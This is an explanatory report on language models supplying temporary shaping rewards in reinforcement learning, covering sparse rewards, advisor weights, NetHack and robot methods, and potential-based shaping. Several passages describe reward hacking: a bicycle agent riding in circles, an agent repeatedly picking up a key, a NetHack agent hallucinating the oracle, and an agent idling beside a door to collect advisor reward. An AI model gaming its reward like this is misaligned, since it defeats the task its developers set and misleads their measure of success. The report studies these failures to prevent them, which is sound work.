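# Language-model rewards as temporary guidance in reinforcement learning

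## Background: sparse rewards, shaping and the language model as advisor

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The reward that defines success is the task reward. Many tasks give it only at the end, and an agent that starts out acting at random may never get that far. One remedy is to have an external language model, the advisor, rate the agent's progress and to give the agent an extra reward, the advisor reward, for behaviour it rates as promising. Developers often lower the weight of the advisor reward to zero during training, so that the finished agent optimises only the task reward.

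### How an agent learns

At each step of training, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as the pieces on a board or the joint angles of a robot arm), chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. It chooses actions using its policy, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

The agent has to weigh rewards now against rewards later. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, give the standard definition of the quantity it tries to maximise, the discounted return:

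return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 delayed by a hundred steps counts for about 0.37. The agent cannot observe its future rewards in advance, so it learns to predict them. A prediction for a state, or for an action taken in a state, is called a value estimate.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two older algorithms, learn values first and derive the policy from them, mostly by picking the action with the highest estimate. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, set out the Sarsa rule. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r, and choosing action a′ in the next state s′, the agent corrects its old estimate Q(s, a):

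Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket holds the prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update. A reward at the goal first raises the estimate for the last action before it, then on later visits the estimate for the action before that, and so on back towards the start. Q-learning differs only in replacing Q(s′, a′) with the highest estimate for any action in the next state, whichever action the agent then takes.

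Proximal policy optimization (PPO) directly adjusts the policy, a neural network that outputs action probabilities. Training makes actions more likely if they turned out better than predicted and less likely if they turned out worse. The predictions come from value estimates, which PPO uses to evaluate actions rather than to choose them. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy.

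### A key, a door and a goal

Both kinds of algorithm stall on DoorKey, a puzzle from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes the 8×8 version, in which a wall with a locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The agent starts in the first room and must find a key, pick it up and unlock the door before it can walk to a goal tile in the second. The positions of the key, door and goal change at random between episodes.

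The agent gets no reward for the key or the door. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the reward for reaching the goal as 1 − 0.9 × t/t_max, where t is the number of steps the agent took and t_max is the number allowed. The reward is therefore at least 0.1 for any success and zero otherwise. A task reward that is zero on almost every step is called sparse.

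An agent acting at random rarely reaches the goal here. MiniGrid offers seven actions, and if the shortest solution takes 20 of them, uniformly random choices will produce that exact sequence about once in 8 × 10¹⁶ attempts. This overstates the difficulty, since many longer routes also reach the goal. But every route must pass two bottlenecks, which *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) identifies. The pick-up action works only in the few positions facing the key, and the door opens in only one state, when the agent is holding the key and standing in front of the door.

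The agent learns nothing until it reaches the goal by chance. If Sarsa starts with all its estimates at zero, then r and both estimates in the bracket stay zero until an episode reaches the goal. The correction is therefore zero too, and the estimates don't change, however many episodes fail. PPO has the same problem, because when every return is zero, no action is rewarded more than another.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much sparse rewards hinder learning. They trained PPO agents for 3,000 episodes with each of ten random seeds and recorded the success rate over the last hundred episodes. With the task reward alone, the agents succeeded 99.8% of the time on a 5×5 grid but 2.3% of the time on an 8×8 grid. The puzzle and the algorithm were the same, so the most likely explanation is that lucky successes became too rare to learn from. Whether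 a reward is too sparse depends as much on the agent's chances of reaching it by luck as on the reward function.

### Shaping, and the bicycle that went in circles

Reward shaping adds rewards for partial progress. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) uses a hand-made version for DoorKey. The agent earns 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It also earns 0.01 for each step towards its current target and loses some reward for each step away. This gives the agent feedback within its first few dozen moves.

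Wang and colleagues had a language model write the shaping reward as a short program and revise it after brief trial runs. Success on the 8×8 grid rose from 2.3% to 97.6%. Shaping hurt on the 5×5 grid, where the agents needed no help. Reward programs that the model wrote in one attempt cut average success there from 99.8% to 85.3%, and results varied widely between runs.

The oldest well-known warning comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent used a form of Sarsa to learn to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres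 around its starting point. It collected reward while approaching the goal and lost none on the way back.

Klassen illustrates the problem with a numerical example that ignores discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction raises the reward for a step forward to 2, while a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of 1. The agent can receive the goal reward only once but can repeat this round trip indefinitely. After a little more than a hundred repetitions, it has collected more reward from the loop than the goal provides.

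This is reward hacking, in which the agent raises its measured reward without serving the task. The learning algorithm worked as intended, since circling was the better policy under the reward the agent received. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced such failures to shaping that is not potential-based. Potential-based shaping has a particular mathematical form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The programs that the language model wrote for Wang and colleagues do not have to take this form, so they are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

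### The total reward and its changing weight

With a language model as advisor, the agent trains on a sum:

total reward = task reward + β × advisor reward

The number β is the advisor weight. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the convention that the agent trains on the sum but is evaluated on the task reward alone. Annealing means lowering β during training, usually to zero.

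Suppose an advisor gives a reward of 0.2, multiplied by a weight β, whenever the agent picks up the key in DoorKey, and the agent discovers that it can drop the key and pick it up again, 20 times in an episode. If the goal reward is 1 and we ignore discounting, this trick earns 4β, while picking up the key once and finishing the puzzle earns 1 + 0.2β. At β = 1, the trick earns 4 and finishing earns 1.2. At β = 0.1, the trick earns 0.4 and finishing earns 1.02. Finishing earns more whenever β is below about 0.26. A small weight can therefore be enough to remove a bad incentive, though an agent that has already learned the trick still has to discover that finishing earns more.

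Published systems follow the same pattern. *LaGEA* (2025), a method for robotic manipulation, adds a weighted signal from a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) to the task reward. The weight starts large and fades as the agent becomes more competent. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) uses a weighted bonus that does not depend on a model's judgement. Its agent is a language model that answers questions, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A correct answer that also resembles expert-guided behaviour earns the bonus, whose weight falls linearly to zero. The stated purpose is to encourage imitation early on while avoiding long-term over-reliance.

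### When the advisor can leave

Removing the advisor makes sense only if the agent still has something to optimise. In DoorKey, the agent still receives a reward for reaching the goal tile when β is zero. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, has no such separate reward. As Yang and colleagues describe it, annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. They then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. If they reduced the reward model's weight to zero, the chatbot would have no objective.

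Bahrpeyma makes the same distinction between reward shaping, which adds to a task reward, and reward replacement, which substitutes for one. With shaping, one can ask whether the extra reward changes the best policy for the task, but with replacement that question has no defined answer unless someone explicitly links the substitute to the original task. People can still evaluate the result in other ways, such as human judgement or a held-out test, but the agent is not training on those.

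The same language model can provide temporary help or define the goal, depending on how developers use it. Yang and colleagues describe prompting a language model to score another model's outputs and using the score as the reward. When a test suite can check the output, as with computer code, the score can serve as temporary help. A poem or a piece of personal advice usually has no such check, so the score itself defines the goal.

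Measuring task success separately from the reward also makes it easier to catch a bad advisor. Wang and colleagues flag a possible problem when an agent's average shaped reward exceeds 0.5 while its success rate stays below 20%. They call the rule a heuristic, not proof of reward hacking. It can't be applied when the reward model defines the goal, because there is then no separate success rate to compare with the reward.

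### From hand-made bonuses to language models

Bahrpeyma traces shaping back to B. F. Skinner's experiments on operant conditioning in the 1930s and to work on training physical robots in the 1990s. At first designers wrote the extra rewards by hand for each task, as Randløv and Alstrøm did. Later researchers turned to advice from people and other agents, which is easier to give than a well-designed reward function but also easier to get wrong. Behboudian and colleagues wanted a learner that could benefit from arbitrary good advice and recover from bad advice. Their method biases the agent's policy towards the advice at the start of learning and gradually lowers the bias to zero, in effect annealing it. Researchers began using language models to supply rewards in 2023, and *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) cites papers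 from that year by Du and colleagues and by Kwon and colleagues as early examples. By 2024 the field was large enough for *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) to sort it by the model's role, with reward design as one of four. Language models are attractive as advisors because they have already learned much general knowledge from text, such as the fact that keys open doors, so the designer no longer has to spell it out for every task.

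Advice from a language model can reach the agent through three channels. The first is the reward, as in the formula above, where the advisor's rating of what the agent did counts towards the total. The second is imitation, in which the advisor names an action and training pushes the policy directly towards it, without waiting for the agent to try the action and receive a reward. Behboudian and colleagues' method is similar to imitation because it acts on the agent's choices and leaves the reward unchanged.

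The third channel is the observation. Jain and Grossmann gave a language model a text map of a grid world, the agent's recent actions and its task, and asked for a suggested next move. They added the suggestion to the agent's input, along with a flag marking whether a hint was present. The agent could learn to follow the hints or ignore them. On the hardest of three tasks, picking up an object described by its location, hints every five steps raised final success from 17.2% to 29.5%. Hints every ten steps raised it to only 18.9%, and hints from a perfect planner raised it to 42.1%. On the easiest task, all the agents ended at or near 100%, but those with hints every five steps reached 50% success after 120,000 frames of experience, compared with 1.08 million for those without hints. In a sample of 30 suggestions from the language model, only 73% matched the best action.

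The channels differ in what happens when the language model is removed. Rewards and imitation targets are used only during training, so the finished policy can run without the language model. A hint is an input to the policy, so an agent that has come to rely on hints may do worse without them. The rest of this report is mainly about reward. With reward, the language model's judgement becomes part of what the agent maximises, so the agent can end up pursuing a mistaken judgement.

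## How a language model's judgement becomes a reward

A reinforcement-learning agent needs a numerical reward, usually at every step, but a language model produces text. The agent also takes far more steps than a language model can comment on. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) ran 480 copies of the dungeon game NetHack at once, producing about 32,000 steps per second. Over a training run of two billion steps, their language model could label only about 810,000 game messages, or about one for every 2,500 steps.

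Researchers have found four ways to address this. They can limit how often they query the language model during training, train a small network to imitate its judgements, have the language model write a program that computes the reward, or have it name subgoals that a program can check with less compute.

### Scoring states directly

The simplest method is to describe the agent's situation to the advisor and request a score. Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, did this in the 8×8 version of DoorKey. After each action, their program writes a prompt with the agent's mission and the objects it can see. Llama 3.2 then rates, from 0 to 10, how much the new state helps the agent reach its goal. The program multiplies this rating by an advisor weight and adds the result to the task reward. It also stores each rating with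 its prompt and reuses it when the same view comes up again.

In *Reward Guidance for Reinforcement Learning Tasks Based on Large Language Models*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show the advisor both the state and the action the agent chose. For simple tasks, the advisor returns +1 for approval, 0 for a neutral judgement or −1 for disapproval, and the program adds this number to the task reward. The prompt can include background knowledge such as the rules of a game.

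If the advisor rates only the state, and gives 8 out of 10 for standing in front of the key, the agent earns that score again on every step it stays there. An advisor that also takes the action into account can give standing still a low score.

The evidence from DoorKey is weak. Quadros and colleagues did three runs with a bonus for unfamiliar states and three with the advisor's scores added to that bonus. With the bonus alone, one run reached average rewards above 0.6, one reached 0.2 to 0.4 and one stayed near zero. With the advisor added, two runs reached 0.3 to 0.5 and one stayed below 0.2. Quadros and colleagues conclude that the combination performs better, but the best run had no advisor, and three runs of each are too few to tell which method is better.

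For robots, the advisor can score camera images. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer three different questions:

- Which of two frames is closer to the goal? The reward is +1 if the newer frame is closer and −1 if the older one is.
- How far along is the task? The reward is a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
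- Is the task complete? The reward is 1 or 0.

To save time, the language model is queried only once every few steps, and its last answer is reused in between. A robot that drops an object just after a query therefore keeps its old score until the next query.

The training labels came from each frame's position in its video, so a frame 70% of the way through got the label 0.7. This assumes that robots and people make steady progress, which they don't in a video with a long pause or a fumbled grasp. Fine-tuning reduced the average error in estimated progress from 0.378 to 0.302, but the share of exactly correct answers hardly changed, from 13.1% to 13.9%. These errors are large, since a program that always answered 0.5 would have an average error of only 0.27 if the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven possible labels.

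Such a program would be useless as a reward, however, because it would never distinguish a better state from a worse one. The agent needs scores that rise, on average, when it makes progress. Wu and colleagues used their models to refine robot policies first trained by imitation. In simulation, all three kinds of score raised the average success rate above that of the starting policy, and the progress scores did best. Even quite inaccurate scores can therefore help. In these runs the model's score was the whole reward, so the agent had no task reward to fall back on if the scores misled it.

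### Learning from comparisons

Judging which of two events is better is often easier than giving each a consistent score. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) built a reward for NetHack from such comparisons. In NetHack, the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. On about 10% to 20% of screens, the game shows a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The advisor receives only these messages, not the map or the agent's actions.

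To collect messages, the researchers trained ordinary agents on the game score for a billion steps and saved episodes along the way. From about 10 million observations they drew 500,000 pairs. For each pair, they prompted Llama 2 70B to summarise its knowledge of NetHack, analyse the two messages, and choose the better one or neither. In the standard prompt, they also instructed it to prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs.

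They then trained a small neural network to give each message a score, r, that fits these choices. The network turns the scores of two messages, A and B, into a probability that the advisor would choose A:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The loss, which training minimises, is the average of the following over all pairs:

- −log P(A over B) if the advisor chose A
- −log P(B over A) if the advisor chose B
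- −½ [log P(A over B) + log P(B over A)] if it chose neither

This is a cross-entropy loss, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the advisor's answer. If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 0, the network gives A a probability of 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the advisor chose A. If it chose B, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the scores closer together or reverses their order. When the answer is "neither", the loss is lowest if the two scores are equal.

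The comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so a score of zero has no natural meaning. The researchers therefore had to decide which messages deserve a reward at all. They used this rule:

advisor reward = r(message) / N(message)^k if r(message) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

The threshold ε removes low scores, which Klissarov and colleagues regard as mostly noise from an imperfect language model. It also removes useful warnings. Messages about kicking the player's kitten get some of the lowest scores, but instead of a penalty they earn zero reward, the same as an uninformative message.

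N(message) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, and k controls how quickly the reward shrinks with repetition. With k = 1, a message with a score of 2 gives a reward of 2 the first time, 1 the second time and 0.67 the third. Ten appearances give about 5.9 in total, compared with 20 without the division. This encourages the agent to look for new events instead of repeating an easy one.

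The advisor does all its work before the agent starts training. The small network then provides the reward using negligible compute, however long the agent trains. But the advisor never evaluates the new agent's behaviour. If the agent reaches a part of the game that the original episodes did not cover, the network has to extrapolate from those episodes.

### What Motif achieved in NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues tested the reward on five tasks. One was to maximise the game score, which gives frequent rewards. Three gave a reward of 50 for reaching the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon. The last gave 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. They compared Motif with agents that had only the task reward, and with agents that also had random network distillation, a bonus for unfamiliar observations.

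The most surprising result was that, on the score task, agents trained only on the advisor reward scored higher than agents trained on the score itself. Combining the two rewards worked better still. Agents trained on the score went down through the dungeon quickly, since new levels bring points, and met monsters they were too weak to fight. Those trained on the advisor reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, which may explain their higher scores.

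Both baselines had a success rate of zero on the tasks of reaching the third and fourth levels, while Motif made substantial progress. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif learned faster but ended with lower performance than random network distillation. An advisor is most useful where the agent would otherwise almost never receive a reward.

On the oracle task, Motif succeeded about 30% of the time when it combined both rewards. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But most of this success came from an exploit in which the agent hallucinated the oracle instead of travelling to it (discussed in a later section). In a modified version where success did not count while the agent was hallucinating, Motif still performed well but succeeded less often.

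These results date from 2023, and Llama 2 is several generations old. Within the Llama 2 family, larger advisors produced more successful agents on the third-level task. The prompt also affected how agents played. Compared with a prompt with no hints about the game, one that favoured gold led agents to collect 106% more of it, one that favoured combat led to 150% more kills, and one that favoured going downwards led to only 17% more descents.

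### Learning the reward during training

Motif relies indirectly on a frequent reward, even when it trains agents for sparse-reward tasks, because its messages came from agents at various points in a billion steps of training on the game score. Many tasks have no such reward to start from.

Zheng and colleagues removed this requirement with a system called ONI, which learns the reward while the agent is training. As the agent plays, the system places its messages in a queue, and a language model on a separate machine labels them, newest first. Training continues without waiting for the labels. Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of turning the labels into a reward:

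- Retrieval: the model labels each message helpful or unhelpful, and the system stores the label in a table. A helpful message earns 1. An unhelpful or unlabelled message earns 0.
- Classification: a small network learns to predict these labels, and a message earns 1 if the network gives it more than a 50% chance of being helpful. Unlike the table, the network can judge messages that the advisor has not seen.
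- Ranking: the model compares pairs, and a network learns from them with the same loss as Motif. Because the set of messages keeps growing, the system continually updates the average and spread that it uses to rescale the scores.

As in Motif, rewards shrink when the same message recurs within an episode. The advisor was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than the one Klissarov and colleagues used. In a preliminary test with Motif's code, Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 on the score and oracle tasks.

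Over five runs, the classification version matched Motif on the score task and on reaching the third and fourth levels, but fell somewhat short on the oracle task. It used none of the billion steps of earlier data. Agents with only the task reward failed completely on all the sparse tasks.

Ranking did no better than classification, even though a ranking, unlike a yes-or-no label, can distinguish a few gold pieces from a large hoard. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because their agents see only the earliest part of the game, where few distinct messages appear. This would also explain why the simple table did well. When the researchers discarded 99% of the labels, the table's performance fell sharply, while the classifier's hardly changed.

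If the reward is learned during training, the reward for a given message can change from one hour to the next as new labels arrive, so the agent's value estimates may reflect an outdated reward.

### Writing the reward as code

A language model can also write a program that computes the reward from numbers in the environment, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a cup. The program runs at every step and takes almost no compute. It works best in simulators, where these numbers are available. Zheng and colleagues point out that it is less clear how such a program could process images or written messages.

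Two systems from 2023 established this approach. In Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, a language model turns a written goal into a Python reward function, then people watch the trained agent and suggest revisions. Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, automates the revisions. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Eureka's standard settings. The model receives the task description and the environment's source code, and writes 16 reward functions. Eureka trains an agent with each function, then gives the model the results and prompts it to write 16 new functions that improve on the best so far. Over five rounds, Eureka tests 80 reward functions. Training the agents takes much more computation than running the language model.

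In this design, the program supplies the agent's only reward. Programs are selected using a separate measure of task success, so the task affects the agent only through that selection. To anneal the advisor, a developer would have to add the program's output, weighted by β, to a task reward, as in the sum from the previous section.

A reward program may crash because it refers to a variable that does not exist. It may also run without errors but give too much weight to a minor term, so that a walking robot earns more for staying upright than for moving. Rewriting the whole program in each round can also discard good parts along with bad ones.

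MLREF, from August 2026, keeps the parts separate. It maintains a pool of small reward modules, each with a name, a description and its own code, and forms the reward as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w_K m_K

In each round, the language model can add a module, delete one, correct a module's code, or replace both its description and its code. The system trains agents with several versions of the pool of modules and keeps the modules from versions that perform close to or better than the best so far. If every version falls too far short, the system returns to the previous pool.

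Liu and colleagues set each module's weight by combining the language model's rating of its relevance with a measure of how closely its output correlates with task performance during training, allowing for a delay between the two. The weights therefore depend partly on results, but a correlation doesn't show that a module caused the improvement. For example, the output of a module that rewards staying alive would rise as the agent improved, even if the module had contributed nothing. On 17 simulated tasks, MLREF outperformed strong baselines by 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation, and its performance fluctuated less between rounds.

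Another way to make reward code easier to write is to split the task into stages. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask GPT-4o to write, in a single response, a list of stages such as "Move to object" and "Grasp object", a function that identifies the current stage from the state, and a function that measures overall progress. The agent's reward is the change in progress between steps, in the potential-based form explained in the next section, plus a bonus for success.

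On two difficult robot tasks, picking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while those trained with Text2Reward or a subgoal method succeeded less than 15% of the time. The reward may not explain the whole difference, because Zhang and colleagues also gave their agents an encoded description of the current stage as input. The method depends heavily on the function that identifies the stage. If that function registers a grasp when the gripper has only touched the object, the agent will be rewarded for the wrong thing from then on.

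### Suggesting subgoals and checking for them

Instead of judging what the agent has done, an advisor can suggest what it should do next. ELLM, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks a language model for suitable goals and rewards the agent when a written description of its behaviour resembles one of them. To measure the resemblance, the system converts both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then computes their cosine similarity:

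similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

ELLM needs a language-model call for every observation, which is impractical over billions of steps. Zheng and colleagues built a faster version that represents each text by its individual words. It came close to Motif and ONI on the NetHack tasks. But when they gave it the goal "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and then the reverse, the two resulting agents behaved almost identically. The two goals contain nearly the same words, so the word-based embeddings could not capture which activity the "not" applied to. ONI, which used a language model to label the messages, produced agents that clearly favoured gold or combat as instructed.

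For robots, the same calculation can compare a camera image with a written instruction. Many of these systems use CLIP, a vision-language model that produces embeddings for both images and text. The similarity between the two embeddings can serve as a reward at every step, without the model generating any text. This method is simple and takes little computation, but an image can resemble the instruction without showing progress on the task.

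Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, tested this directly on a correct run of a simulated robot arm pressing a button from above. They plotted several vision-language rewards alongside the simulator's hand-written reward, which tracks progress using the true positions of the objects. CLIP's reward fluctuated and often fell as the arm approached the button, even though the arm was moving correctly. LIV and FuRL, which adapt the embeddings for robot tasks, did not solve the problem, and their rewards stayed below zero throughout the run.

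This was one run of one task, and the hand-written reward used a different scale, so the plot shows whether the rewards move in the right direction but not how large their errors are. Two other checks suggest the same weakness. When Zhou and colleagues compared images of five tasks from three camera angles, the embeddings grouped by camera angle rather than by task. When they compared the images with the tasks' written instructions, correct pairs stood out only weakly from incorrect ones.

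Their own method, MARVL, makes four changes. It fine-tunes the image encoder on 500 images from several viewpoints, so that the embedding depends less on the camera. It divides each task into stages, each with an instruction and a target image. It then draws a line in embedding space from the starting image to the target image and shrinks any differences that do not lie along this line:

P(x) = [ α ddᵀ/|d|² + (1 − α) I ] x

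In this formula, x is the embedding, d is the direction from start to target, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. At α = 0 the embedding stays the same, and at α = 1 only movement along the line from start to target counts. Finally, MARVL records scores during the first 10,000 steps to estimate the level of background noise, and pushes later scores at that level towards zero.

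On eight simulated tasks with five runs each, MARVL outperformed the other vision-language methods. It matched the hand-written reward on pressing a button and closing a window, and beat it on pushing an object and opening a door. Without the noise filter, performance on the button task collapsed. Removing the stages or the projection slowed learning but did not reduce final success. MARVL also needs target images, which the researchers collected by hand for the main experiments. An automated version that used generated images learned faster, though its results varied more.

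*Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) bases rewards on estimates of which subgoals are complete, rather than on similarity scores. At the start of each episode, the system gives a vision-language model the first image and asks it to list subgoals, such as a red cube being in a red bowl, and to answer yes or no on whether each is already complete. A separate vision model then tracks the objects. Because the first answers may be wrong, the system maintains 100 guesses about which subgoals are complete. The vision-language model also supplies code that specifies where an object would be if a subgoal were or were not complete. The system uses this code to compare each guess with the tracked positions and keeps the guesses that fit best. The reward depends on how the estimated completion changes.

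On four simulated tasks, with three runs each, the agents completed about as many subgoals as those trained on the simulator's true state. They also did better than agents trained with two other vision-language methods, one based on reward code and the other on image comparisons. The result suggests that a model's occasional mistakes do less harm when the system keeps checking the model's answers against later evidence.

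### How the judgements go wrong

A false positive is a reward for something that does not help with the task. Zhou and colleagues observe that irrelevant robot movements often receive small positive scores because the image broadly resembles the instruction. If the agent can collect a false reward of 0.02 at every step indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99, the total is 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, which is twice the largest possible reward for solving DoorKey.

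Motif's reward has false positives of a different kind. Klissarov and colleagues found that the advisor tended to prefer longer messages, regardless of content. "It's a wall" was also among the highest-scoring messages. With the prompts that favoured gold or going downwards, one of the messages whose scores rose most was "In what direction?", which the researchers connect with opening doors. But NetHack displays this message whenever the player starts a command that needs a direction, so the agent can trigger it with no door nearby.

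The advisor's explanation sometimes reveals a mistake that isn't apparent from its choice. Llama 2 preferred a message about a staircase up and an orcish helm to one about solid stone. It explained that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, when a staircase up leads the other way. The preference may still be reasonable, since the helm could be useful, but the reward network learns only from the choice, so it will also learn to reward the staircase.

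False positives usually do more harm than missed rewards. An agent whose advisor misses a useful event learns more slowly but can still discover the event's value from the task reward, whereas rewarding a useless event trains the agent to seek it out. An advisor that is right about 95% of randomly chosen states can therefore be wrong much more often about the states where a trained agent spends its time.

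Another problem is that similar states can get inconsistent scores. A change of camera angle can alter an image's score when nothing in the scene has moved. The wording of the prompt can matter too. Klissarov and colleagues found that a prompt with nearly the same meaning produced about the same results on the score task but a different strategy on the oracle task. Agents can average out random errors over many visits to a state, but not an error that always accompanies a certain camera angle or phrase, because it looks like a real feature of the task. Storing the advisor's answers ensures that a given description always gets the same score, even if that score is wrong.

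An advisor's judgements can also fail to account for what the agent is physically able to do. Motif's advisor receives a message about an event but no information about the agent's available actions. Klissarov and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the same approach can work with any set of controls. But the advisor may then reward the agent for finding an item it cannot use. They give this as one reason for dividing the reward by the number of times a message has appeared, which stops the agent from fixating on such items. The agent still earns the full reward the first time the message appears in each episode.

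Eureka and MLREF have a partial safeguard here because they train an agent with each reward before deciding whether to keep it. If a program rewards a movement the robot cannot make, task performance will stay low and the search will favour other programs. Direct scoring and similarity rewards do not include this test.

### Cost, density and typical errors

The table compares the four routes. Density means how often the agent receives a reward that can guide it.

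| Route | Cost | Density | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | A model call at every step, every few steps, or for each new description | High | Inconsistent scores, and repeated reward for staying in a well-rated state |
| Learned from comparisons or labels | 500,000 comparisons before training in Motif, or labels for about 0.04% of steps during training in ONI | Medium: only when a message appears and scores well | False positives from wording, and rewards for things the agent cannot use |
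| Reward code | Few model calls, but up to 80 training runs in Eureka | High | Badly weighted terms, or wrong conditions for moving between stages |
| Subgoals | From one set of questions per episode to a model call for every observation | Low if only completed subgoals count, high with similarity scores | False matches, and sensitivity to wording or camera angle |

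## When the advisor's reward changes the goal, and when it does not

An advisor's mistakes do the most damage when they change which behaviour earns the most reward. Whether this happens depends on the form of the reward as well as the quality of the advice.

### Staying beside the door

An agent stands beside a door. If it goes through, it receives a task reward of 10 and the episode ends. If it stays, it receives a task reward of 0 and faces the same choice again. The advisor treats being near the door as progress and gives a reward of 2 for every step the agent stays there. The program multiplies this reward by the advisor weight β, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

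Going through at once is worth 10. Staying for ever is worth:

2β + 0.9 × 2β + 0.9² × 2β + … = 2β / (1 − 0.9) = 20β

The agent therefore does best by staying whenever β exceeds 0.5. At β = 1, staying is worth 20, twice as much as going through, but an agent that stays never completes the task.

Waiting for a while and then leaving is never the best choice. Staying for n steps before going through is worth 20β + 0.9ⁿ(10 − 20β). Each step of delay lowers this total if β is below 0.5, because the bracket is positive, and raises it if β is above 0.5, because the bracket is negative. As β falls past 0.5, the optimal policy switches directly from never leaving to leaving immediately, though an agent that has already learned to stay can take much longer to change.

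The threshold also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. It equals the task reward times (1 − γ), divided by the advisor's unweighted reward per step. With γ at 0.99, staying forever is worth 200β and the threshold drops to 0.05. In this example, a developer can work out a safe weight by hand. In a real task, nobody knows in advance which states the advisor will overrate or how long the agent could stay in them, so a reward that is safe at any weight would be useful.

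### The potential-based theorem

The advisor in this example pays the agent for being in a promising place. Potential-based shaping pays it for moving to a more promising place and charges it for moving to a less promising one. Each state s has a potential Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Here γ is the discount factor, and s and s′ are the states before and after an action. The potential Φ can be any bounded function of the state, as long as it is zero once the episode has ended.

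To prove this, add up the extra rewards as the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. So does γ²Φ(s₂), and so does every later potential except the last. After T steps, the total is:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends at step T, Φ(s_T) is zero. If it never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks towards zero as T grows, because γᵀ does and Φ is bounded. In both cases the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount, so the best policy does not change. In a random environment, the terms cancel in every run and therefore also on average.

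Behboudian and colleagues give the same result in terms of optimal action values. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change.

In the door example, let Φ(door) = 2 and Φ(end) = 0, with β = 1. Going through now earns 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 8. Each step of staying earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2, so staying forever is worth −0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = −2. Going through is still better by 10, as it was without an advisor. For any weight β, the two values are 10 − 2β and −2β, so the gap is always 10 and there is no longer a threshold at which staying becomes better.

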